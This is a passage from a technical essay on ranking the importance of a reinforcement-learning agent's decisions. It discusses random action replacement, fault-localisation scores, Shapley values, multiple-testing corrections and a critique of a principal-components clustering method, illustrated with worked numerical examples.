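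If no rollout reaches a state, there are no outcomes to compare, so the importance of its decision can't be estimated. Pouget and colleagues give such states the lowest possible score, so a state at the bottom of the ranking may be either unimportant or untested. A few visits may not be enough either. If decisions are replaced at a rate of 0.2, a state that comes up in five rollouts has a 33% chance of never having its decision replaced.

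Holding the choice for the whole rollout also affects what the estimate means. Suppose the grid agent walks up to a wall where the policy would turn, and the draw replaces that decision. The agent repeats "move forward" and bumps into the wall. Its view hasn't changed, so the same decision is replaced again, and the agent keeps trying to move forward until time runs out. Overriding the turn only once would have lost it a single step. The estimate therefore measures the effect of never making this decision during a run. McNamee and Chockler define the effect of an action by changing it at one time step only, but their experiments use a sampling procedure similar to Pouget and colleagues'.

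### Replacement rate and number of rollouts

Pouget and colleagues set the replacement rate by hand, at 0.2 for MiniGrid and the Atari games and 0.4 for CartPole. If the rate is too high, almost every rollout fails and the agent's behaviour stops resembling the policy's. If it is too low, many states never have their decisions replaced.

For a single decision, the best rate μ would be one half. The variance of the estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/(*n*μ(1 − μ)), where *n* is the number of rollouts that reach the state, so a rate of 0.2 requires about 1.6 times as many rollouts as a rate of 0.5 for the same precision. But the same rate applies to every other decision. If success requires keeping all three of a particular set of decisions, the agent succeeds in 51% of rollouts at a rate of 0.2 and only 12.5% at a rate of 0.5, so the lower rate gives a better balance of passes and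 failures.

The rate μ also changes the effects, because it determines how much of the rest of the policy remains around each decision. Suppose the agent succeeds if it keeps either of two decisions, A and B. Keeping A then matters only if B has been lost, so its effect equals μ, which is 20 points at a rate of 0.2 and 80 points at a rate of 0.8. If the agent needs both decisions, keeping A matters only if B remains, so its effect is 1 − μ, which is 80 points at a rate of 0.2 and 20 points at a rate of 0.8. Levin and Chockler generate one suite of rollouts at a low rate, to find decisions whose loss ruins a mostly intact policy, and another at the complementary high rate, to find decisions that are enough for success when most others are gone. They do not report the rates they used.

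Kekić and colleagues, who add noise to actions instead of replacing them, must similarly choose how strong to make the noise. They measured the average reward at a range of strengths and picked the strength at which it began to fall noticeably. On artificial data with a known right answer, weaker noise made that answer harder to recover.

Pouget and colleagues ran 5,000 rollouts each for MiniGrid and CartPole. For the Atari games, they report 1,000 in their list of settings but 500 in their account of the computing required. The difference matters for uncommon states, such as one with a rate of 0.2 when pass rates are near one half.

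| Rollouts | Standard error, state met in every rollout | Standard error, state met in 5% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 points | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 18 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points | 8 points |

With either Atari figure, the order of the less common states will owe a lot to chance, unless their effects are very large.

Running the rollouts takes most of the time. Pouget and colleagues needed about 29 minutes to produce a ranking for MiniGrid, 10 minutes for CartPole and 21 to 36 minutes for each Atari game, using one server with a graphics card and capping Atari runs at 600 steps. The time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, and the method requires no retraining.

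Levin and Chockler run the policy several times with the same set of states replaced and average the returns, which gives a more reliable score for each set. To estimate the average effect of one decision, though, it is better to draw a new set for each rollout. Let σ² be the variance between different sets and ν² the variance between repeated runs of the same set. With *B* rollouts and *k* runs per set, the mean return has variance (*k*σ² + ν²)/*B*, which is smallest when *k* is 1.

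Repeating each disturbance makes more sense for methods that need to know how outcomes vary under it. Kekić and colleagues draw 100,000 noise patterns and run each one 100 times, for a total of ten million rollouts. Collecting these took about 150 processor core-hours for each pendulum policy and about 3,400 for a simulated table-tennis robot.

### Unfamiliar states

Each replacement can take the agent somewhere it would not go by itself, as when the grid agent misses its turn at the hole. Pouget and colleagues count this as a benefit because it lets them rank decisions in parts of the environment that the policy normally avoids.

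In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and then pushed them off course. They let an agent play for a few hundred steps, made it take 10 or 20 random actions, and then gave it back control. In the states that followed, the agent's network consistently overestimated the reward still to come, whereas in normal play its errors were small and averaged about zero. Agents played worst on boards that no sequence of moves could have produced, such as boards with a few line segments already filled in. An agent that had started every training game with 50 random actions did better than the standard agent in every condition.

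The same detours distort the estimates. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) started trained agents from the middle of successful runs by other agents. Agents trained with PPO, a common method, to control a simulated humanoid robot fell in 3.9% of normal runs, but in 81.6% of cases when they took over from other PPO-trained agents. The positions were recoverable, since the other agents had continued from them successfully. Lan and colleagues observed that each agent balances in its own posture and has trouble returning to it from a different one. A four-legged robot, which is much harder to knock over, failed in only 3.5% of cases.

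Replacing a few actions may not take an agent as far from its usual states as another agent's run does, but the results suggest how an estimate could mislead. Suppose a default action tilts the humanoid slightly and it falls, although another policy would have recovered. The estimated effect of the replaced decision will be large, which is correct for this policy, but the underlying weakness is the policy's poor recovery. An engineer who studied only the top-ranked decision could miss that weakness.

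A decision can also rank high because it rescues the agent from trouble that other replacements caused, even though the intact policy may rarely get into that trouble. A lower replacement rate reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The analyst can also run some rollouts without replacements, count how often the policy reaches each state, and report that frequency next to the effect. If a decision raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in a state that comes up in one of every thousand rollouts without replacements, it adds at most about 0.05 points to the intact policy's success rate.

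## Scoring single decisions

After the rollouts finish, the analyst can score each decision from the rollouts that reached its state. Let *K* be 1 if the agent kept the decision and 0 if it took the default action. Let *Y* be the outcome, either a return or 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The effect of the decision is *m*₁ − *m*₀, where *m*₁ is the mean of *Y* over the rollouts with *K* = 1 and *m*₀ is the mean over those with *K* = 0.

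These two means are enough to derive the link between covariance and effect that appeared in the eight invented rollouts. The covariance equals the average of *K* × *Y* minus the product of the two separate averages. If the agent keeps the decision with probability *p*, which is one minus the replacement rate μ, the average of *K* is *p*. The average of *K* × *Y* is *pm*₁, because rollouts that replaced the decision add nothing to it. The average of *Y* is *pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀. Together these give

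Cov(*K*, *Y*) = *pm*₁ − *p*(*pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

so the covariance is the effect multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that 1,000 rollouts reach a state and end as follows.

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision kept | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Decision replaced | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The agent passes in 75% of the rollouts that kept the decision and 25% of those that replaced it, so the effect is 0.50. With *p* = 0.8, the covariance is 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.08. The overall pass rate is 0.65, so the variance of the outcome is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The correlation is 0.08/√(0.16 × 0.2275), or about 0.42.

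All states in a suite share the same *p*, apart from chance variation, so covariance and effect rank them in the same order. Correlation can rank them differently because it also divides by the spread of the outcomes. Suppose one decision raises the pass rate from 80% to 100% and another raises it from 30% to 70%, both with *p* = 0.8. The second has twice the effect but a lower correlation with the outcome (0.33 against 0.41). An analyst who wants to know how much a decision changes the outcome should therefore rank by effect.

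The standard error of the effect is √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)/*n*₁ + *m*₀(1 − *m*₀)/*n*₀), where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of rollouts that kept and replaced the decision. In the example it is about 0.034, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43 to 57 points. The 200 rollouts that replaced the decision contribute four fifths of the squared standard error. If the outcome is a return, the variances of the returns in the two groups replace *m*₁(1 − *m*₁) and *m*₀(1 − *m*₀).

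### Scores from fault localisation

Pouget and colleagues start from the same four counts but combine them with formulas from spectrum-based fault localisation, a method for finding software bugs. A tester runs a program on many inputs and records which statements each test executes and whether the test passes. Each statement gets a "suspiciousness" score, which is higher the more strongly its execution is associated with failure, and a programmer inspects the highest-scoring statements first.

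The tester does not choose at random which statements run, so these scores can mislead in the same way as logs. *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) describes a bug in Google's Closure Compiler, where a condition contained "<" instead of "≤". Two of 6,050 tests failed. Ochiai, one of the best-known scores, tied the faulty condition with 23 other variables and ranked it 17th. The condition decides whether the code inside its branch runs, so it confounds the scores of that code.

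The paper's own technique, UniVal, adjusts for such common causes by predicting how each run would have ended if a variable had taken a different value. UniVal ranked the faulty condition fifth. Leaving the faulty condition out of the adjustment for a correct one moved the correct condition above it in the ranking.

Rollouts with random replacements don't need this adjustment. As Küçük and colleagues explain, when an investigator assigns a treatment at random, the difference between the group averages estimates the treatment's average causal effect.

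Pouget and colleagues nevertheless use four of the standard formulas, where EP and EF are the numbers of passed and failed tests that executed a statement, and NP and NF are the numbers of passed and failed tests that did not. To apply the formulas to a policy, Pouget and colleagues count a decision as executed if the agent kept it. The example therefore has EP = 600, EF = 200, NP = 50 and NF = 150.

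| Score | Formula | Value as printed | Value with passes and failures swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | EF / √((EF + NF)(EF + EP)) | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Tarantula | (EF/(EF + NF)) / (EF/(EF + NF) + EP/(EP + NP)) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Zoltar | EF / (EF + NF + EP + 10,000 × NF × EP / EF) | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| Wong-II | EF − EP | −400 | 400 |

As printed, the formulas give high scores to whatever is associated with failure. That works for finding bugs but not for finding decisions that help the agent pass. If the decision in the example made no difference, and 65% of rollouts passed either way, its Ochiai score would be 0.53. The actual decision raises the pass rate by 50 percentage points but scores only 0.38, so the printed formula would rank it below a decision with no effect.

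Pouget and colleagues use Tarantula to score the decisions on the grid agent's path. As printed, the formula gives 0.5 to a decision that makes no difference and less to one that helps. Their picture of the path ranks turns above straight steps, so they almost certainly reversed the counts in their code.

Their definitions do not show how they reversed the counts, and there are two obvious ways to do it. Swapping passes and failures gives the values in the last column. Swapping kept and replaced decisions gives high scores when replacing a decision is associated with failure, and the example's Ochiai score is then 0.57 instead of 0.83.

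*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) applies the four formulas to pixels, and the same question arises. The method masks random parts of an image, counts a pixel as executed if it is visible, and counts a test as passed if the classifier still gives the original label. The printed formulas would then give a low score to a pixel that supports the label. Anyone reusing either method should check the direction of the scores in the released code, or try the method on a case where the right answer is obvious.

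### Ochiai and covariance

With passes and failures swapped, the Ochiai score is EP/√((EP + NP)(EP + EF)). To see how this relates to covariance, write *K* for every rollout as one list of ones and zeros, and *Y* as another. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The correlation is the same cosine after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. Without that subtraction, part of the score has nothing to do with the effect. If *q* is the pass rate among the rollouts that reach the state, then

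Ochiai = √(*pq*) + Cov(*K*, *Y*)/√(*pq*)

In the example this is 0.72 + 0.11, so a decision with no effect would still score 0.72. That baseline rises with *q*, so the score favours states where the agent usually passes whatever it does. The table compares the example with two other invented states, again with *p* = 0.8 and with passes and failures swapped in all four scores.

| State | Rollouts | Pass rate, kept | Pass rate, replaced | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
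|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1,000 | 75% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 400 |
| Straight step near the goal | 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 720 |
| Essential decision in an uncommon state | 100 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80 |

Only Tarantula ranks these states in the order of their effects. Ochiai ranks the useless step near the goal above the decision worth 50 points. If the analyst swaps "kept" and "replaced", the bias reverses, and Ochiai favours states where the agent usually fails.

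Wong-II excludes the rollouts that replaced the decision, so it doesn't compare outcomes with and without it, and its score grows with the number of visits. Zoltar is close to zero unless the agent almost never fails with the decision or almost never passes without it. This strictness suits a program with a single bug, which every failing test must execute, but an agent can fail for many reasons.

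Tarantula scores are unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 100 rollouts reach a state, all 80 that keep the decision pass, and 19 of the 20 that replace it also pass. The estimated effect of the decision is 5 percentage points, based on a single failure. Tarantula still gives this decision a score of 1.00, the same as the essential decision.

Pouget and colleagues compute all four scores because no formula is best for every program. They report the best result at each point in their tests, so their main results do not show which formula to prefer. When the replacements are random, the estimated effect is a better choice than any of the four scores because it has interpretable units, is zero on average for a useless decision, and has a standard error.

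### Changing one action at one step

McNamee and Chockler define the importance of a decision directly as a causal effect. For an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, their score is

*C*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*a* at step *t*) − average of *V*(*a*′ at step *t*) over random actions *a*′

Here *V* is the expected return from the start of the run if the agent takes the given action at step *t* and follows its policy at every other step. The score compares outcomes under two actions, whereas the fault-localisation scores measure how often a kept decision and an outcome occur together.

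The random action may be the one the policy chose, which makes the score smaller. On the narrow bridge described earlier, going straight is 60 points better than steering, but only 40 points better than a random choice among the three actions.

A more important difference is that the agent's other decisions stay in place. Suppose the grid agent gets two chances to turn towards the hole and needs only one of them. Changing either turn alone doesn't reduce the reward, so both score zero, even though an agent that missed both would never reach the goal.

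An analyst could estimate this score by running the policy until it reaches the state, tossing a coin to decide whether to override its action once, then letting the policy continue. This needs no more access than the other designs, but each rollout tests only one decision. Testing 1,000 decisions with 1,000 rollouts each would take a million rollouts, whereas a suite with many random replacements provides data on every state it visits.

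McNamee and Chockler do not say how they estimated the score. If their rollouts also replaced other decisions, as those of Pouget and colleagues did, the estimates depend on the replacement rate, which is not in the score's definition. In McNamee and Chockler's grids with lava, the resulting ranking did about as well as fault localisation.

### How the effect depends on *p*

When an analyst replaces many decisions in each rollout, the effect of each one depends on how often the agent keeps the others. In the earlier example with decisions A and B, the effect of A is *p* if the agent needs both and 1 − *p* if either is enough.

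Sometimes two decisions have to match. Suppose a driving policy moves into the left lane (decision A) and later takes the left exit (decision B), while the default is to stay in the right lane and take the right exit. Both routes lead to the destination, but the car misses its exit if it mixes them. If the policy keeps A, it succeeds when it also keeps B, which has probability *p*. If it replaces A with the default, it succeeds when it also replaces B, which has probability 1 − *p*. The effect of A on the probability of success is the difference, 2*p* − 1.

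| The rollout passes if the agent keeps | Effect of A at *p* = 0.8 | Effect of A at *p* = 0.5 | Effect of A at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both decisions | 80 points | 50 points | 20 points |
| At least one of them | 20 points | 50 points | 80 points |
| Both or neither | 60 points | 0 points | −60 points |

At *p* = 0.5, each of the matching decisions has zero effect, and so zero covariance with the outcome, although together they determine it. More rollouts would not help, because the true effect is zero at that rate. Scores for single decisions can thus miss what decisions do jointly, which is why Levin and Chockler look for groups. At *p* = 0.2, the effect is negative, because the agent usually takes the default at B, and keeping A then leaves the car in the wrong lane.

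At the replacement rates Pouget and colleagues chose, a matching pair would show effects of 60 points in MiniGrid and the Atari games but only 20 in CartPole, even though the decisions would be equally important in every environment.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

The same reasoning extends to any number of decisions. Let *v*(*S*) be the mean outcome when the agent keeps exactly the decisions in a set *S* and replaces all others. If *S* does not contain decision *i*, adding *i* changes the mean outcome by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). Suppose there are *n* decisions in total and the agent keeps each one independently with probability *p*. If *S* has *k* decisions, the probability that the agent keeps exactly *S* from the *n* − 1 decisions other than *i* is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. The average contribution of *i* at that value of *p* is the sum of the changes over all such sets *S*, each weighted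 by its probability.

At *p* = 1/2, every set has the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The result is the Banzhaf value, which originally measured a voter's power by how often that voter's choice would decide a vote. Averaging the contribution over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives a set of size *k* the weight *k*!(*n* − 1 − *k*)!/*n*!. These are the weights of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

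For two decisions, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are always equal. In the table above, each value is 50 points when the agent needs both decisions or just one of them, and zero when the decisions must match. When the agent needs all of three decisions, the effect of each is *p*², so the Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the Shapley value is 1/3. Shapley values always add up to the difference between keeping every decision and replacing every decision, which is 1 in this case, but Banzhaf values need not.

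These values cover all rollouts, and the decision contributes nothing in those that never reach the state. The analyst therefore has to multiply the effect measured among rollouts that reach the state by the share of rollouts that reach it. If that share is one fifth at *p* = 1/2, and the effect among those rollouts is 50 points, the Banzhaf value is 10 points. For the Shapley value, she has to multiply separately at each *p*, because the replacement rate also changes how often the agent reaches the state.

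She can run suites at several rates and average the results. With *p* at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average of *p*² is 0.33, close to the exact Shapley value for three necessary decisions. She must estimate the effect separately at each rate before averaging, because pooling the rollouts would make the rate a confounder. Rollouts with few replacements are more likely both to keep any given decision and to pass.

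Sun and colleagues have this problem in their image tests. To balance passes and failures, they mask more pixels after each test that keeps the label and fewer after each test that changes it. Suppose half of the test images have 20% of their pixels masked and keep their label 90% of the time, while the other half have 60% masked and keep it 30% of the time. Over all the images, the label would survive 70% of the time when an irrelevant pixel is visible and 45% of the time when it is masked, so the pixel would appear to have an effect of 25 percentage points. This inflates every pixel's score by a similar amount, so the ranking may change little, but the scores do not measure effects.

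The right choice of *p* depends on the purpose. The Shapley value gives credit to decisions that back each other up, which McNamee and Chockler's definition would score at zero. But half of the Shapley value's weight falls on values of *p* below one half, where the agent has lost most of its decisions and may behave nothing like the intact policy. To understand the policy as it will run, an analyst should keep *p* close to 1 and report the value used.

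### Ranking thousands of states

A standard error describes the uncertainty about a state the analyst chose in advance, but a state at the top of a ranking is there because its estimate is large, and some estimates are large only by luck.

Suppose a suite of 1,000 rollouts at a replacement rate of 0.2 covers 10,000 states, with 50 rollouts reaching each state. Suppose also that half of the rollouts pass and that none of the decisions matters. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of about 18 points. Testing each state at the usual 5% level would flag roughly 500 states as important. The top-ranked state would typically have an estimated effect of around 60 points, which is larger than the real effect in the example.

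Ochiai makes this worse because it ignores how many rollouts support a score. With passes and failures swapped, a state that only one rollout reached gets the maximum score of 1 if the agent kept its decision there and passed. If the decisions make no difference, *p* is 0.8 and the pass rate is 65%, then 52% of the states reached only once would tie for first place. The effect is undefined for these states, since a comparison needs at least one rollout of each kind.

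The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of states. With 10,000 states, an estimate must be at least about 4.6 standard errors from zero to pass, and the chance of one or more false entries is then at most 5%. The decision in the example passes, at more than 13 standard errors. A state with 50 visits would need an effect of about 81 points to pass, and one with about 130 visits would need 50 points.

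The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows a few false entries in the list but limits their expected share. The analyst computes a *p*-value for each state, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the decision made no difference. She sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* at which the *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/10,000, and accepts the first *k* states. If 200 states qualify, an estimate needs to be only about 3.3 standard errors from zero.

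Both methods need accurate *p*-values, and the usual approximation is poor for states with few visits. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and here all the estimates come from the same rollouts. Shuffling the data avoids both problems. For each state, the analyst randomly reassigns the kept and replaced marks among the rollouts that reached it, which breaks any link with the outcome. She recomputes all the effects, records the largest, measured in standard errors, and repeats this a few hundred times. An effect in the original data that exceeds the largest shuffled one in 95% of the repetitions is unlikely to be due to chance.

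Pouget and colleagues give no standard errors for individual states and do not correct for the number of states. These omissions matter less for their main test, which evaluates the whole ranking and can tolerate some false entries near the top, than for an engineer who reads the first ten states as an explanation of the policy.

Even real effects tend to be overestimated at the top of a ranking, because luck helped put them there. The analyst can remove this bias by using one suite of rollouts to pick, say, 20 states and a fresh suite to estimate their effects. She then has only 20 comparisons to correct for, so an effect needs to be about 3 standard errors from zero instead of 4.6.

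## Finding groups of decisions that matter together

Scores for single decisions can miss decisions that only work in combination, such as the lane change and the exit in the driving example. In their paper on single decisions, McNamee and Chockler suggested that later methods look for combinations of actions in different states. Levin and Chockler follow this suggestion and conjecture that in complex environments no single state matters very much.

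The method records which states the agent kept or replaced in good and bad rollouts, and turns each record into a list of weights. It then uses principal components to find groups of states whose weights vary together, and tests these groups in new rollouts.

### Recording sets of states

Levin and Chockler use two suites of runs, with replacement rates μ and 1 − μ. In the plus suite, where the rate is above one half, the analyst uses only successful runs and records the set of states in which the agent kept the policy's decision. In the minus suite, where the rate is below one half, she uses only failed runs and records the set of states in which the agent took the default action.

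The sampling works like the on-the-fly procedure of Pouget and colleagues, except that the marks persist for several rollouts, a number Levin and Chockler call τ. The environment resets after each rollout, but every state keeps its mark, and only states the agent has not yet met get a new draw. The analyst records the final set with the average return over the τ rollouts.

The set can grow as the rollouts proceed. With τ = 5, the agent might reach some state for the first time in the fifth rollout. That state joins the set and is assigned the set's average return, although its decision could have affected only one of the five rollouts.

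Successes in the plus suite can also be very rare. If the agent needs five decisions to succeed, then at a replacement rate of 0.8 it keeps all five with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so 10,000 sets would include about three successes. Failures in the minus suite can be rare too when decisions back each other up, because the agent fails only after losing all of them.

### Weighting the records

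Levin and Chockler adapt their weights from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to judge how important a word is to a document. The ordinary formula multiplies the word's share of the document by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. In the adapted version, recorded sets take the place of documents and states take the place of words. The entry for a state in a recorded set is

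*m* × (*R*² − *T*) × 1/log_δ(*c* + δ)

where *m* is 1 if the set contains the state and 0 otherwise. *R* is the set's average return, rescaled so that the lowest in the suite is 0 and the highest is 1. *T* is 0 for the plus suite and 1 for the minus suite. The count *c* is the number of recorded sets that contain the state, and δ is a number above 1 that controls how much common states lose.

If δ = 2 and a state appears in 14 sets, the frequency factor is 1/log₂(16) = 1/4. In a plus-suite set with *R* = 0.9, the entry is 0.81 × 1/4, or about 0.20. In a minus-suite set with *R* = 0.2 and the same count, it is (0.04 − 1) × 1/4 = −0.24. If the state had appeared in 62 sets, the factor would be 1/6 and the first entry would fall to about 0.14.

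Levin and Chockler square the return because this separates the best rollouts from the merely good ones. In the minus suite, however, squaring gives the worst rollouts similar weights. Returns of 0 and 0.3 give weights of −1 and −0.91, so a total failure counts for little more than a moderately bad run.

They also say that states in small groups that enabled a large reward will get large scores. But the adapted formula drops the division by document length, so it does not account for the size of the set. A state in a set of five gets the same entry as a state in a set of 500 if the return and count are the same. Anyone implementing the method should also avoid the formula in the first version of Levin and Chockler's paper, which omits *m* and so gives a state a weight that does not depend on whether the set contains it.

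### From covariances to clusters

The remaining steps are:

1. Build a table with a row for each state and a column for each recorded set. Levin and Chockler build one from the plus suite, one from the minus suite and one from both.
2. Compute the covariance between every two rows, which gives a covariance matrix for the states.
3. Find the principal components of this matrix and take the σ components with the greatest variance.
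4. In each component, select a fixed share η of all states, choosing those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. These states form a cluster.
5. For each cluster, run the policy with only the cluster's decisions kept, and record the average return. Rank the clusters by this return.

The method therefore has six numerical settings, in addition to the default action, the pass condition and the state abstraction.

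| Setting | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Replacement rate in one suite (the other uses 1 − μ) | Above one half, smaller sets of kept states but fewer successes |
| *N* | Number of sets the analyst samples in each suite | More precise covariances |
| τ | Number of rollouts for each set | More reliable returns, but fewer sets for the same computing time |
| δ | Base of the logarithm in the frequency factor | Smaller penalty for common states |
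| σ | Number of clusters from each table | More candidates to test |
| η | Share of all states in each cluster | Larger clusters |

The paper gives no value for any of the six, so a reader who wants to repeat its experiments on Bowling, Krull and other games has to look in the accompanying code.

Step 5, a direct experiment, is the strongest part of the method. The covariances only propose groups, and a useless group will do badly in the new rollouts however large its coefficients were. But the experiment can't recover a group that no component proposed. It also tests each cluster alone, so if success requires both decisions A and B and they are in different clusters, both clusters will appear worthless.

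### An example with four decisions

The following calculation checks the method independently and does not come from Levin and Chockler. Suppose the agent makes four decisions, A, B, C and D, and keeps each with probability one half. Its return is the sum of 1 for keeping both A and B and 0.2 for keeping C. D has no effect. The single-decision effects are 0.5 each for A and B, 0.2 for C, and 0 for D.

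To show the effect of the return weights alone, the calculation includes all 16 equally likely combinations, not just the successes, and leaves out the frequency factor. After rescaling, the four possible returns of 1.2, 1, 0.2 and 0 become 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Each entry is *R*² if the agent kept the decision and 0 if not. The entries have this covariance matrix:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
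| A | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| B | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.048 |
| D | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.080 |

The first principal component is about (0.59, 0.59, 0.45, 0.33) and accounts for 84% of the variance. A and B have the largest coefficients, as they should. But D's coefficient is more than half of A's, even though D's covariance with the return is exactly zero.

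The weighting causes this. D's entry is close to zero in a rollout with a poor return, whether or not the agent kept D, but it is large half the time in a rollout with a good return. D's entry is therefore higher on average when the return is high. The same is true of A's entry, so the two vary together.

The second component is about (−0.06, −0.06, −0.47, 0.88), so the irrelevant decision has the largest weight in it. With clusters of two, the method would propose A with B, and C with D. Step 5 would then rank A and B above C and D, because keeping only A and B gives a return of 1, compared with 0.2 for C and D.

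Relevant decisions are harder to isolate in larger problems. If the agent makes 96 more irrelevant decisions, the coefficients in the first component are about 0.19 for A and B, 0.14 for C, and 0.10 for each of the 97 irrelevant decisions. With η at 10%, the ten members of the first cluster are A, B, C and seven irrelevant decisions that rank above the other 90 because of chance variation in the sample. Most of this cluster would therefore mislead an engineer who read it as an explanation.

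The full method can change which of the four original decisions has the largest entry in the first component. Suppose a rollout passes if its return is at least 1. Of 1,000 rollouts, about 250 pass, and all of these keep both A and B. Their returns are 1 without C and 1.2 with it. If the analyst rescales returns within the recorded sets, these become weights of 0 and 1, so every set without C gets a weight of zero. The first component is then about (0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.32), and C ties with A and B.

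The frequency factor lowers A and B further, because they appear in all 250 sets and C appears in only 125. With δ = 2, the component becomes (0.51, 0.51, 0.59, 0.36). The factor penalises decisions that every success requires, because they appear in every recorded success.

Whether the frequency factor has any effect depends on whether the data are standardised, meaning that every state's entries are rescaled to the same variance. Levin and Chockler describe principal component analysis as starting from standardised data. *Seven confluence principles*, a comparison of methods for assigning charges to atoms, points out that multiplying a variable by a constant does not change the components of standardised data. Within one suite, the frequency factor is a constant for each state, so standardising would cancel it. Standardising would also raise D's coefficient in the 16-combination example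 from 0.33 to 0.43.

### What the covariances capture

Levin and Chockler expect states that were important together to have large scores together. The next table shows how far selecting rollouts by outcome achieves this when we ignore the return weights and look only at membership. It covers pairs of decisions that fully determine whether a rollout passes, plus an irrelevant pair, with each decision kept half the time.

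| The rollout passes if the agent keeps | Covariance of the kept decisions among successes | Covariance of the replaced decisions among failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions | 0 | −1/9 |
| At least one of them | −1/9 | 0 |
| Both or neither | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Either, both or neither (irrelevant pair) | 0 | 0 |

When one decision is enough, the three successful combinations are equally likely. Each decision appears in two of the three and both appear together in one, so the covariance is 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9. When the agent needs both, every success includes both, so neither varies and their covariance is zero. The minus suite doesn't help with this pair either. Losing either decision is enough to cause failure, so failures often include one replacement without the other, and the covariance is negative.

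Selection by outcome works for the matching pair, such as the lane change and the exit. The two decisions always occur together among successes, so their covariance there is 1/4 and their correlation is 1. Single-decision scores would miss this pair because each decision has zero effect alone.

If the agent needs both decisions in a pair, A and B, any positive covariance between them must come from luck in the environment or from the return weights. If the agent passes 90% of the time with both decisions and 10% of the time otherwise, luck produces a covariance of about 0.06 among successes. The return weights produce covariance because they rise and fall together for A and B, whose entries both equal *R*² in every successful set. As the four-decision example shows, these weights also create covariance with decisions that do nothing.

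Multiplying by *R*² can also hide real relationships. Suppose either of two decisions is enough for success, and the rescaled returns of the successes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whichever decision the agent kept. Multiplying by *R*² then changes the covariance from −1/9 to about +0.02, so two decisions that substitute for each other look like weak partners.

### States the agent never reached

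In the plus suite, a zero entry means either that the agent replaced the decision or that it never reached the state. When the entries combine these two cases, states covary simply because they lie on the same route. Pouget and colleagues separate the cases by counting only rollouts that visited the state.

Suppose half of the successful rollouts pass through a corridor of 20 states, and none of the decisions there matters. At a replacement rate of 0.8, each corridor state appears in 10% of the recorded sets, and any two appear together in 2%. Their covariance is only 0.02 − 0.1² = 0.01, but the 20 states together produce a component with variance 0.28. At the same rate, a matching pair that the agent always reaches would produce a component with variance 0.11, so the corridor would rank first even with equal return weights.

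Combining the two suites introduces a similar problem. All entries are positive or zero in the plus suite, and negative or zero in the minus suite. Suppose two irrelevant states each appear independently in 20% of the sets in both suites, with weight 0.5 in the plus suite and −0.5 in the minus suite. Their covariance is zero within each suite but 0.01 in the combined table. The component with the most variance may then mostly separate one suite from the other.

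An analyst can avoid all of this by recording each decision as 1 − *p* when the agent kept it, −*p* when the agent replaced it, and 0 when the agent never reached the state, where *p* is the probability of keeping a decision. She then multiplies these values by the return weight. An irrelevant decision now averages zero at every level of return, on every route and in each suite, so it has no expected covariance with anything else. She has to save both the kept and the replaced states from each rollout, but Levin and Chockler's sampling procedure returns only one of the two sets.

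In the four-decision example with all 16 combinations, this coding changes the first component to (0.62, 0.62, 0.48, 0), which removes D from it. But D still has variance and makes up the whole second component, so the new rollouts in step 5 remain necessary.

### More states than recorded sets

These calculations use exact covariances, but a real suite gives only estimates, and with thousands of states the matrix has millions of entries. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, study data with one true component plus independent noise in every variable. They prove that the estimated first component approaches the true one only if the number of variables becomes negligible compared with the number of observations. Otherwise the noise keeps distorting the estimate, however much data the analyst collects, because there are so many directions to search.

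*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) calls this inconsistency perhaps the least recognised of the problems with high-dimensional data. A standard formula shows its size. Let γ be the number of variables per observation. Let ℓ be the extra variance along the true component, in units where the noise in each variable has variance 1. In large samples with Gaussian noise, the angle θ between the estimated and true components satisfies

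cos²θ ≈ (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

if ℓ² is greater than γ. If it is smaller, cos²θ is close to zero, and the estimate contains almost no information about the true component.

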